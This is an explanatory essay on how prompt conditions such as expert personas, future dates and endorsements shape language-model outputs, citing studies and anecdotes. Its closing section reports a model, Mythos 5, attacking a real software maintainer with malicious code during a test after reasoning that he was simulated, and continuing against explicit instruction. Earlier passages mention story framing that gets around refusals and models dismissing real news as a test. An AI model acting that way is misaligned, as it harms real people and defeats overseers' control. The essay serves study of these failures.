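In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (May 2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions, which covered 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The first prompt gave no role, and the second gave a generic one, such as "an experienced cardiologist". The third gave the detailed role description, out of 38, that a program found most similar to the question by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The fourth gave a description that another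 language model chose from the closest matches. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.373 |
| Role matched by similarity | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 | 4.349 |
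| Role chosen by a model | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.382 |

All three expert prompts made the answers seem deeper but less clear. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, and the averages barely changed. Answers to the prompts with detailed roles were much longer and often had more warnings and technical terms.

Roles helped a little when people wanted advice. On 850 such questions, including one from a person with chest pain when climbing stairs, answers averaged 4.403 with a role chosen by a model and 4.376 with no role. On 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, answers were better without a role, averaging 4.435 compared with 4.319.

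Even the gain in depth is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a language model acting as judge may favour professional terminology, so it could give high scores for depth to answers that only sound expert. They also tested only one answering model, which was small and already about two years old, and used artificial questions.

#### Losses on factual questions

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, even a minimal expert description reduced accuracy from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent, and a long one to 66.3 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, a model with no persona correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when prompted as a maths expert.

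They suggest that models learn facts mostly in pretraining, and that a persona activates instruction-following behaviour that interferes with recall. That behaviour comes from post-training, which also teaches models about tone, format and when to refuse. Personas did better on tasks that depend on these. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. Expert personas raised scores for extracting information from text by 0.65 points out of 10, but lowered coding scores by the same amount.

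Some of the losses may have little to do with knowledge. When the prompt named an expert in the matching subject, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the social science part of MMLU fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent, below the 25 per cent or so expected from random guessing among four options. A model that had only forgotten some facts should do at least as well as guessing, so the persona may have stopped it from giving its answers in the form the scoring program expected.

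Hu and colleagues then tried to keep the benefits without the losses. Their system, PRISM, has a model answer questions with and without a persona and compare the two answers twice, in opposite orders. It keeps the persona's answer only if that answer wins both times. Further training teaches the model to produce such answers without the persona, and a small added component decides when to use what it has learned. For Qwen2.5-7B, prompting with the matching expert raised a combined score from 71.8 to 72.2, while PRISM raised it to 73.5, so most of the improvement came with the added selection and training.

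### Why the gains are small

Post-training may already have made a capable author the default. Developers reward models for good answers, so an assistant starts out writing as a competent professional, and the word "expert" adds little information. If the model already gives a 90 per cent probability to an expert author, then by Bayes' rule, naming one can raise the probability of an excellent answer by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Xu and colleagues built such a condition into a smaller model by training it on their expert answers. Codex, which had no post-training of this kind, improved when its prompt contained good work. In normal games, the chess model resembled a modern assistant in that lowering the skill estimate made it play much worse and raising it hardly helped.

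A related technique also seems to have lost its effect. In early work, adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved accuracy by about 36 per cent on average, but Vaugrante and colleagues found no average improvement. They observed that the latest models seem to reason step by step without being asked. But GPT-3.5 often didn't, and the instruction didn't help it either, so unprompted reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

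A better default also doesn't explain why accuracy sometimes falls. One explanation is that post-training changes how a model interprets a role label. An author's job in web text is evidence of what the author knows, but a chatbot treats a job named in its instructions mainly as a request for a certain manner, and responds with more terminology and more caution. The scores for depth and clarity fit this explanation well. So does a result from Hu and colleagues on R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length. Its average score on open-ended tasks rose from 6.51 to 6.73 with the matching expert, and to 6.75 when averaged over all twelve personas, most of them unrelated to the task. The extra text seems to have helped regardless of the expertise it named.

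The choice of questions matters too, because in the mixture formula the author's identity changes the answer only if different authors would answer differently. An exam question usually appears in the training data with the correct answer, regardless of who copied it out. If the model has learned the answer, it will probably give it under almost any author's name, and if it hasn't, the name can't supply it. A long proof or a game of chess involves many choices, and skill affects each of them. Expert prompts could therefore matter more for research than for exams, but none of these persona studies included a task like producing a research result.

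The default and the choice of questions together probably explain most of the lack of improvement in accuracy, and the change of manner explains why judges sometimes prefer the answers anyway. A direct test would give the same expert label to a model before and after post-training, on long tasks whose results a program can check. The 2025 and 2026 studies tested only post-trained models, so we can't tell from them whether the label carries no information or only information the model already assumes.

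## Prompts dated in the future

A prompt that names an expert can at best produce what experts write now. If nobody alive has solved a problem, the prompt may need to specify an author who will solve it later, and the simplest way to do that is to give the text a future date. The most ambitious example is Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000, which the model would generate in one sample.

Two thousand years of work might still fail, and Jermyn noted that the most probable worlds matching the prompt could then be ones in which the researchers are confused but have published a textbook anyway. He suggested sampling several textbooks from slightly different histories, with different amounts of time and money, then comparing them and checking their proofs with software. Comparing the books would probably catch fewer errors than checking the proofs, because the same model would write all the books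 and could repeat a mistake in each.

### Five years of a research forum

In a follow-up post, Jermyn asked what remains possible if a model can't handle worlds very unlike our own. Such a model might fail to imagine a different past. Told that the industrial revolution never happened, it might still put aeroplanes in the sky because its training data is full of them. He therefore assumed a model that copes only with plausible futures, and proposed three ways to get research from it:

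- "Generate" asks for the contents of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on AI safety, as they will be in five years.
- "Direct" adds a mild condition, for example that researchers have spent more of those five years on the parts of the problem that the user considers most important.
- "Ask" lets the five years pass and then requests a post about what the researchers wish they had done instead. The user could learn the drawbacks of a research plan without having to follow it.

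A user could draw many samples with each method and use the answers to choose the next questions. The samples would cover many possible five-year histories, but none would contain more than five years of consecutive work. That may be enough for a problem that people can divide into parts and work on separately, but it is not enough for one that takes fifty years of steps that each depend on the one before.

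A later date would give the simulated researchers more time but would also make it more likely that a deceptive AI system had written the research. Jermyn considered conditions that would delay such systems. For instance, a US ban on exporting AI chip designs might delay them by a few years while the US built new factories.

He also considered a shortcut in which the user asks for research from five years ahead, then tells the model that this research exists today and asks for the next five years. Four rounds would give twenty years of progress without the model ever having to predict a world more than five years away. But the second prompt describes a very strange present, in which five years of research has appeared at once. Suppose the model gives one chance in a trillion to people having done this unaided, and one in a million to a powerful hidden AI system having done it. The second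 explanation is then a million times more probable, so the model will continue the text as if such a system had written the research, which is what the user wanted to avoid.

People can still read the predicted research, develop it themselves and ask better questions. Jermyn's objection doesn't apply to this, but the work then proceeds only as fast as people can understand and check it.

### The counterfactual present

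Jermyn's follow-up post assumed a model trained to predict later observations from earlier ones. Ordinary pretraining presents documents in no particular order, and the model has to infer a document's date along with the other hidden causes of the text. The training data contains many documents with future dates, but people in the past wrote all of them, as novels, forecasts or jokes. So the most accurate continuation of a page headed "2050" may be what a present-day writer would put there. Hubinger and colleagues describe such a model as simulating a counterfactual present, an imagined version of today in which the condition holds.

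Readers of the 2022 posts had made a similar objection. One searched the posts' website for writing presented as coming from the future and immediately found a game in which people wrote Wikipedia articles as if from later years.

Whether a model predicts the real future depends on what it assumes its training data includes. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the data also containing genuine documents from 2050, and that, if it does, these outnumber the invented ones by a hundred to one. By Bayes' rule, a page headed "2050" then has about a 9 per cent chance of being genuine. If the model instead assigns a probability of 1 in a million, the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. Pretraining provides little evidence about which probability is right, because every document in it comes from before the cutoff, the date at which the data ends.

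Hubinger and colleagues did not think it absurd for a model to predict data from later than its training data. Training datasets span many years, and developers often pretrain a model on one year's text and then train it further on the next year's. But the researchers guessed that the models of the time mostly predicted counterfactual versions of the present.

If a prompt is dated in the future, a model that predicts the present writes only what someone might plausibly have written by now, even if it is capable of more. The prompt can still help if the model infers a present in which the whole field is further along. For a very impressive result, however, the model may judge it more likely that the text is fiction.

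#### Asking a model whether articles are genuine

Hubinger and colleagues gave excerpts from newspaper articles to text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, and asked whether the excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing in the article tied it to a particular year.

The pattern was inconsistent. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted articles with obvious errors, such as a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections in years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. Because it missed such errors, its rejections are weak evidence of how it treats dates. Judging an article is also a different task from continuing one. There is more direct evidence from GPT-3.5, which tended to use "today" for the real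 present when told to write from a future date. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

They also withdrew one of their own examples. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", text-davinci-003 wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. An earlier draft had shown the effect of adding a future date to the heading, but after further tests they decided that the effect was not clearly real. They replaced the date with "ARC Technical Report", after the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The model then wrote an introduction announcing a full solution but gave none. Naming the organisation had changed what the document claimed, which is much easier than changing what its author knows.

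### Training with real dates

Hubinger and colleagues expected that developers could train models to predict the real future, and suggested two ways to do it. The first is to present the training data in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text written after everything it has already been trained on. Answering a question about next month then resembles the training task.

It is difficult to choose the size of the time steps. If the data arrives continuously, the model only learns to predict the next moment, but if developers leave gaps of several years, the internet's whole history provides only a handful of examples. A model that reliably predicts short steps could take many in a row, but each prediction would build on earlier ones, so errors could accumulate.

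The second suggestion is to mark each training document with its true date and web address. A user could then enter a future date where the model has only seen true ones. A novelist can write "2050" at the top of a chapter, but the marker would still show the year the novel was published. Hubinger and colleagues advised developers never to let a false marker into the training data. Users could still enter false dates later, as long as the model has learned that the markers describe training documents and not whatever a user types.

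Dhingra, Cole and colleagues had already tried date markers on a small scale in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). They further trained T5, a language model from Google, to fill in hidden names and dates in news articles from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each example, and another on the same articles without the prefix. They then tested how well both filled in gaps in articles from 2019 and 2020, which neither had been trained on.

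The prefix improved the predictions slightly. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between, was 13.58 with the prefix and 14.37 without it. A third version, trained only on articles from 2018, did much worse, at 23.30, so the amount of data mattered more than its closeness in time.

Dhingra and colleagues also tested facts that change, such as which team a footballer plays for. The model with prefixes scored better than the one without on 2019 and 2020, but none of the models predicted a fact that had changed after the training period. The prefix helped the model carry forward facts that stayed the same.

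The year prefix also made the model's uncertainty more realistic. As the year moved from 2019 towards 2029, the model grew less confident in its 2018 answers, and its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before. On a small set of questions about later years, it was less sure where a basketball league would hold its next all-star game than where Seattle's Space Needle would be. For years after 2022, though, it became less certain even about facts that never change.

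A future date in the prompt can lead a model to write what a good forecaster would expect, at least for dates a few years ahead. But even a good forecaster is mostly uncertain about 2050, so each sample with that date is one guess at what people might be writing by then. Better forecasting makes the guesses more realistic as a group, though any particular theorem or cure in them may still be wrong.

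### Stories set after the event

Chatbots let researchers test future dates without training a model. In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021 about events in 2022. Some prompts asked directly for a prediction, while others asked for a story, set after the event, in which someone mentions the outcome. In one story, a family watches the 2022 Academy Awards as the presenter reads out the nominees and announces the winner. Two assistants together ran each prompt 100 times.

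| Award and winner | GPT-4 correct when asked directly | GPT-4 correct in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from refusals. Asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to answer in almost half the trials and named several people in another 26 per cent. It gave a single name in only 26 trials, and 19 of those (73 per cent) correctly named Smith. With the story, 97 per cent of single-name answers were correct. For Best Actress, the story raised this figure from about 22 per cent, hardly better than picking one of five nominees at random, to 42 per cent. These improvements are far smaller than those in the table.

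The stories also made the model give the same answer more often when it was wrong. GPT-3.5's stories named J. K. Simmons as Best Supporting Actor 83 per cent of the time and Kotsur twice in 100 trials.

Later information might have leaked into the models. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking about outcomes nobody could have predicted from the training data, such as winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in a college basketball tournament. The models failed on all of them. This makes a general leak unlikely, though the training data could still have included a few later documents about films.

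The economic forecasts are harder to explain if the model was working out how events would unfold. GPT-4 refused to predict inflation directly. When a story had Jerome Powell, the chair of the US central bank, read out the past year's monthly figures, its predictions were spread widely around the results of a survey of consumers' expectations. They were no more accurate one month after the training data ended than eleven months after. Telling the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine, which was true and had a large effect on prices, made its inflation figures lower and less accurate. A model reasoning forward from 2021 should have predicted the nearest months better and become more accurate when told about the invasion. It seems more likely that the model was inventing a plausible speech for Powell.

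In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models that rarely refused. The 464 questions came from the forecasting website Metaculus and concerned events after the models' training data ended. Each model received the same news summaries with both prompts. The direct prompt told the model it was an expert forecaster. The narrative prompt asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened.

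The narrative prompt did worse than the direct prompt for 11 of the 12 models. Lu measured errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. OpenAI's o3 scored best with the direct prompt, at 0.135, but scored 0.199 with the narrative one. The exception, a large Qwen3 model, improved from 0.192 to 0.187 with the narrative prompt, well within the margin of error.

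The wording of the script may explain part of the loss. Lu told the models emphatically that the two forecasters are never wrong, because otherwise some scripts had them sighing over a failed prediction. This could encourage extreme probabilities, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when they are wrong. Even so, the larger and better controlled comparison shows no sign that placing the narrator after the event helps the models use hidden knowledge of the future. The earlier advantage probably came mainly from getting around refusals.

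### Predicting a direction and producing a result

Someone who prompts a model for Alignment Forum posts from five years in the future wants to know what researchers will have found. But a future paper's findings are harder to predict than its topic and general method, which often follow from already visible trends that a model can learn from text.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, measured how well models predict the easier part. They reduced each paper from three large machine learning conferences to a research question and up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired it. A model then had to use these to write a proposal with a hypothesis, a method and planned experiments. A search found the ten papers from 2025 most similar to the proposal, and another language model rated how closely the proposal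 matched each one. The highest rating became the proposal's score.

Training on 2,823 examples from 2024 improved the proposals. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 69.7 after training, up from 63.0 with prompting alone, a gain of 10.6 per cent. Two smaller models gained about 5 per cent each. Every example pairs earlier papers with a later one, so this resembles training in time order. It shows that such training can teach a model something about where a field is going.

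The research question already contained much information about the future, because Wang and colleagues derived it from the later paper, though they tried to remove that paper's main ideas. The untrained model scored 62.6 with the question alone, nearly as much as with all the inputs, but 51.3 with only the earlier papers. Someone using such a model to predict future research would have to supply the question, and knowing which question to ask is already a large part of the prediction.

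The gains were also smallest for experimental details, the part of the proposal closest to an actual result. For Qwen2.5-14B, the details score rose by about one point, compared with more than five for the hypothesis. For Llama-3.1-8B, the details score fell by three points. These scores don't measure whether a hypothesis is true, and they favour mainstream work, because an original idea that nobody published in 2025 has nothing to match.

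Other evidence suggests that the proposals were reasonable. Graduate students compared 60 of them with proposals reconstructed from published papers, and preferred each kind 25 times, with 10 ties. Wang and colleagues also picked two high-scoring proposals and had a coding program carry them out. Both succeeded, and one, a method for choosing between reasoning strategies, improved accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.17 per cent. Two successes with high-scoring proposals don't show how often an ordinary one would work. Both results also came from running the experiments, after the model had written its text.

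*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches the same difference mathematically. It defines a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. Statisticians usually estimate the probability of seeing something new by counting the things seen exactly once. If 5 in every 100 butterflies caught belong to a species caught only once, the next butterfly has about a 5 per cent chance of being a new species. The same count indicates how much probability a well-calibrated model should give to statements outside its training data.

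Most of those statements are false. Discoveries have essentially no probability under earlier theorists' assumptions. The 2026 work assumes a fairly small frontier of plausible conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it. A model that stays near the frontier has a real chance of producing a discovery, but the frontier also contains false statements, so discoveries remain partly mixed with hallucinations (confident false statements). A future date might move a model towards the frontier, but it would not distinguish the true conjectures there from the false ones.

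This problem is more serious for some subjects than for others. A proof follows from axioms the model already has, so a capable enough model could find it, and a program could check it. But the outcome of a drug trial depends on facts about human bodies that nobody has observed yet. A model can describe the trial and predict its result with some probability, but putting a future date in the prompt doesn't provide the missing measurements.

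### Models that stop in the past

To test the textbook idea, developers could train a model only on text from before some historical date, ask it for a scientific paper from twenty years later, and compare the answer with what scientists found. In 2022 Jermyn doubted that there was enough text from before the internet to train a good model, but several groups have since trained models on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists TimeCapsuleLLM, TypewriterLM, GPT-1900 and Talkie. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930.

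Such a test is meaningful only if no later knowledge has leaked into the training data. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI systems to convert scanned pages into text because those systems can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes checks on TypewriterLM and similar models with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The models gave lower probability to descriptions of events from around their cutoff dates onwards than to descriptions of earlier events. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff can still come from a modern account that slipped into the data.

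Surprise is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a Classical Chinese model whose data ends in 1840 on chronicles that historians compiled later. The model's surprise increased for the years after the cutoff, but so did that of other models trained on old text, including one whose training data contained the chronicle used in the test. Surprise may increase for a later period because the training data contains little about it, even if it contains something.

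Questions about inventions later than a model's training data can produce confident nonsense. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) gives examples from another Classical Chinese model. In flawless grammar, the model explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin as a matter of ritual jade. This is an extreme counterfactual present, since the model placed each unfamiliar word in the world of its training data. The test was hardly fair, though, because an invention's name alone doesn't indicate what problem it solves. A better prompt would describe the problem and the knowledge available at the time.

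The opposite experiment is to prompt a modern model to write as if from the past. This ought to be easier, because the training data contains real text from the period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found the results unconvincing. Depending on the model, up to 20 per cent of the outputs contained giveaways such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, avoided later ideas but wrote less fluently and less cogently. If a date in a prompt doesn't work reliably even for a period the model has read about at length, it is a weak way to make a model write as if from the future.

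A success by a historical model would also need careful interpretation. Suppose someone samples a thousand papers on gravity from a model whose training data ends in 1910, and one of them contains the central idea of general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A modern physicist could find that paper quickly because they already know the theory. A physicist in 1910 would have had no simple way to pick it out from a thousand fluent papers, and a user today who asks for the research of 2050 has the same problem.

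## Fiction, error and hoax as explanations of an improbable condition

A prompt that calls for a breakthrough describes an improbable event, and a description of such an event usually has a more ordinary source than the event itself. A page titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" might come from someone who has solved the problem, but it might also be part of a novel, a joke or an overconfident paper. If one of these is a more probable source than a real solution, an accurate predictor of text is more likely to continue the page as that kind of text than as a real solution.

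Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this kind of inference with Hubinger himself. Suppose a model is given the observation that he has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little information about him, it may infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area may infer an earthquake instead. A user therefore can't tell what a model will infer from a condition without knowing what else the model has learned.

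### The odds of a genuine solution

Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million to a document with this title that contains a genuine solution, and one in a thousand to one whose claim is false, through parody or overclaiming. The odds are then 1 to 1,000 against a genuine solution. If the prompt adds an endorsement by a respected researcher, which genuine solutions receive 50 per cent of the time and false ones 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the odds improve to 1 to 20. A second, independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 50 again, to 2.5 to 1 in favour. Together, the two endorsements raise the probability of a genuine solution from 0.1 per cent to 71 per cent.

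This calculation assumes that nobody fakes the endorsements. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of the false documents is an elaborate hoax, and that hoaxes carry endorsements as often as genuine solutions do.

| Endorsements in the prompt | Odds of a genuine solution, no hoaxes | Odds with hoaxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 10.4 |
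| 3 | 125 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

When hoaxes are possible, the first endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 34, the second about 2.9 and the third about 1.04. Further endorsements add almost nothing because the first two have already ruled out nearly all the ordinary false documents. That leaves genuine solutions, with a prior probability of one in a million, and hoaxes, with a prior probability of one in a hundred thousand. If hoaxes are as likely to carry endorsements as genuine solutions are, no number of endorsements can raise the odds of a genuine solution above 1 to 10.

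A user who invents endorsements for a prompt is doing the same thing as the hoaxer.

### Two titles for GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues gave this title to text-davinci-003, which produced an essay denying that a single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" (for the Alignment Research Center) before the title, the model produced text promising a full solution. Neither output shows the model's best attempt at the problem. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a paper with that title today probably wouldn't contain a solution, so the essay is a sensible prediction. They also sampled at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable next token. If the model gave a genuine solution a probability of 0.1 per cent, that solution would almost certainly not appear.

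The second output is harder to interpret. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the model at least seemed to be making a real attempt, but that they knew only that it had predicted an article claiming to solve the problem. The organisation's name may have made the model predict a more capable author, or only a more confident introduction. OpenAI had also fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which complicates the comparison. The earlier davinci model, which was only pretrained, also seemed to predict no solution under the bare title, though at temperature zero it tended to repeat itself and recite memorised text.

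A more informative experiment would use a problem whose answer a program can check, then count the correct answers under each title. A title that changes only the introduction would not change that count.

### Why a condition can't state a fact

Hubinger and colleagues explain the limits of observation conditionals with a diamond in a vault, an example from earlier work on getting models to reveal what they know. A camera shows the diamond in the vault. The diamond may be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. A user can condition the model on the camera's picture but not on the diamond being in the vault, because only the picture reaches the model. Any inference about the diamond depends on how often each situation would produce that picture.

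A commenter on Jermyn's post about Alice raised the equivalent problem for text, asking whether a prompt could distinguish worlds where something is true from worlds where everyone who writes about it wrongly believes it. Because people make mistakes, a prompt may describe only the beliefs of whoever wrote it. Jermyn replied that conditions could include many kinds of observation besides text. The commenter answered that examples such as newspaper reports are still observations of beliefs, since a company that announces it has solved alignment may be mistaken.

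The objection is correct, but conditions still have some value. A company is more likely to announce success if it has succeeded, so an announcement makes success more probable, though it is hard for the user to know by how much.

### Parody and honest error

Parody is perhaps the easiest unwanted explanation to recognise. Hubinger and colleagues observe that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would be a good title for an April Fools' Day post, even if the user meant it as a serious prompt. If the model continues with a joke, the user will probably notice within a page and can change the prompt.

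Honest error is harder to rule out than fiction or hoax, because a mistaken author writes like a successful one, cites the same literature and may have sincere endorsements from colleagues who missed the same flaw. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. A model that had learned from such cases would be right to continue some well-received announcements with a wrong proof.

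Evidence against parody may do little to rule out error. A sober journal and three serious reviewers make a joke very unlikely, but a subtly mistaken paper is nearly as likely to have them as a correct one. Jermyn's Confused Alice, who sincerely overrates her own work, could satisfy many of the same conditions. So a user who rules out fiction may still get a serious, well-regarded paper with an error that only an expert would detect.

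### A model that recognises its prompt

A model may also infer that nobody published the text and that a user typed it to get a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues expected this explanation to become more likely as conditions became stranger, because training data contains many prompts followed by their outputs. The most accurate continuation might then be more of the prompt, so a user who had described a brilliant textbook would get more description instead of the textbook's contents.

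One response is to make the prompt indistinguishable from real data. For instance, a user could keep only the prompts that a second model classifies as genuine observations. This works only if the second model is as good at spotting fakes as the first. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that this approach would succeed, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number formed by multiplying two primes. A computer can multiply two proposed factors in an instant, but nobody has published the right ones, so a user can't write a convincing page from a world in which someone has. The prompt could leave the factors out, but omitting exactly the part that is hard to fake may itself suggest that the prompt is fake.

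They had more hope for a model that identifies its input as a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the condition were real. They thought training could plausibly produce such a model, but were quite uncertain. They also expected companies to work on the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends its prompts is useless.

Today's chatbots answer questions instead of continuing their text. But a chatbot that recognises it is being prompted may interpret an improbable condition as a request for creative writing. If a user asks for a textbook from the year 4000, it could write an entertaining imitation that isn't based on any prediction of what researchers might know by then.

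### Remedies and their limits

Hubinger and colleagues considered fiction a minor problem that more observations should solve. To show that a textbook is serious, they suggest conditioning on its web page on several different days, its absence on 1 April, technical analyses by other people, news reports from reliable sources and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers. Each observation helps to the extent that it would be unlikely if the textbook were fictional, mistaken or a hoax. A mistaken textbook is nearly as likely as a correct one to be online on several different days. A cryptographic signature would be strong evidence against a hoax, but only the researcher who holds the private key can produce it. Without that researcher's cooperation, a user can only write that someone checked a signature, which is easy to invent.

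More detail also creates more opportunities for contradiction. If a video contains subtle violations of the laws of physics, a model may infer that it comes from an animated film. One proposed remedy is to condition on another model's output, for example that a picture contains a dog, without supplying any particular picture. The main model can then fill in a picture that is consistent. But the other model's output is still an observation, and it may be wrong.

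Hubinger and colleagues proposed markers of true date and web address for predicting the future. These markers could also rule out much of the fiction, since a reliable marker for nytimes.com restricts the text to pages from that site. However, as they point out, such metadata is only another observation and could be false or mislabelled. Even a reliable address can't rule out honest error, because good journals and newspapers publish mistakes.

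A more plausible condition makes strange explanations less likely. People the model simulates may also notice when a condition is implausible. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone running a company by repeatedly simulating an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that his answers were controlling a business, conclude that he was in a simulation and behave differently. A condition that could easily occur in the real world would arouse less suspicion, but the more probable a condition is, the smaller its maximum effect.

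Another explanation is that an AI wrote the text, which could be dangerous if that AI is deceptive. More evidence that the text is excellent can make this explanation more probable.

### Models that doubt the real date

Since late 2025, users have seen a commercial model treat true statements as fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes what happened when its writer asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. The summary of the model's reasoning that Google displays described the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario". The model treated the date given in its instructions, 18 November 2025, as being in the future, and it treated GPT-5 as a model that didn't exist.

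The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument with Gemini 3 about the year. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and images from 2025, and it insisted that they were fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. The model accepted the date once it could look up current information.

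Karpathy's articles were like the endorsements in the hoax example. One person supplied all of them, and someone who would fake one might fake ten, so each additional article had a likelihood ratio near 1. A live search came from a different source, but Gemini didn't always accept its results as real either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a set of examples from February 2026, includes a question about who leads the US Department of War. Gemini searched the web and, in its reasoning, described the news it found as "alternate reality or satire". In response to another question, it called the search results almost certainly simulated and treated the situation as a likely test.

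The more basic mistake was in the prior probabilities. People always use a model after its training data ends, often by a year or more, so the most ordinary explanation for a later date and unfamiliar news should be that both are real. Training on old documents alone doesn't teach a model this. GPT-3.5's inconsistent rejection of articles with later dates was an early example of this problem.

These anecdotes don't show how often the model doubts its input, because users chose them for their strangeness. In the February examples, Gemini could suspect that a premise was false and still work out what followed from it, which is the behaviour Hubinger and colleagues hoped for. It named the right official, and the writer found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though after much wasted reasoning. But Gemini could find the answers to these questions in its search results, while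 a model asked for unknown research can't find that research in its prompt.

### Artificial scenarios

Developers of safety tests have a similar problem to a user with an improbable condition, because they want a model to treat an invented situation as real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has examined cases of models mistaking invented situations for real ones, and the reverse. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real person during one of its cybersecurity tests after concluding that the person was simulated. The model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project that the person maintained.

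*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons the model gave. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise because the project contained CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should have left the odds unchanged.

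Järviniemi and colleagues then reran the situation with simulated tools and added facts to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that an attack would cause real harm and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

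This is difficult to explain as a mistake about probabilities, because such mistakes should fall on both sides. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that allowed the model to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training for task completion caused it, though they call their evidence for this cause indirect. For conditioning, the result means a model's answer to "is this real?" may be a poor guide to the premise it acts on.

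In a second experiment, they placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The results of the models' commands were invented. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated this in its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 per cent, and each of the other models in fewer than 10 per cent.

One of Mythos 5's mistakes in these challenges resembles the RSA-2048 problem. The model checked the digital certificate of what appeared to be GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Certificates are easy to verify and practically impossible to forge, so it concluded that the site was real. But the simulation had also invented the result of the check. The difficulty of forging a certificate helps a model only if it does the check itself. Opus 5 considered the possibility of an invented result in its reasoning.

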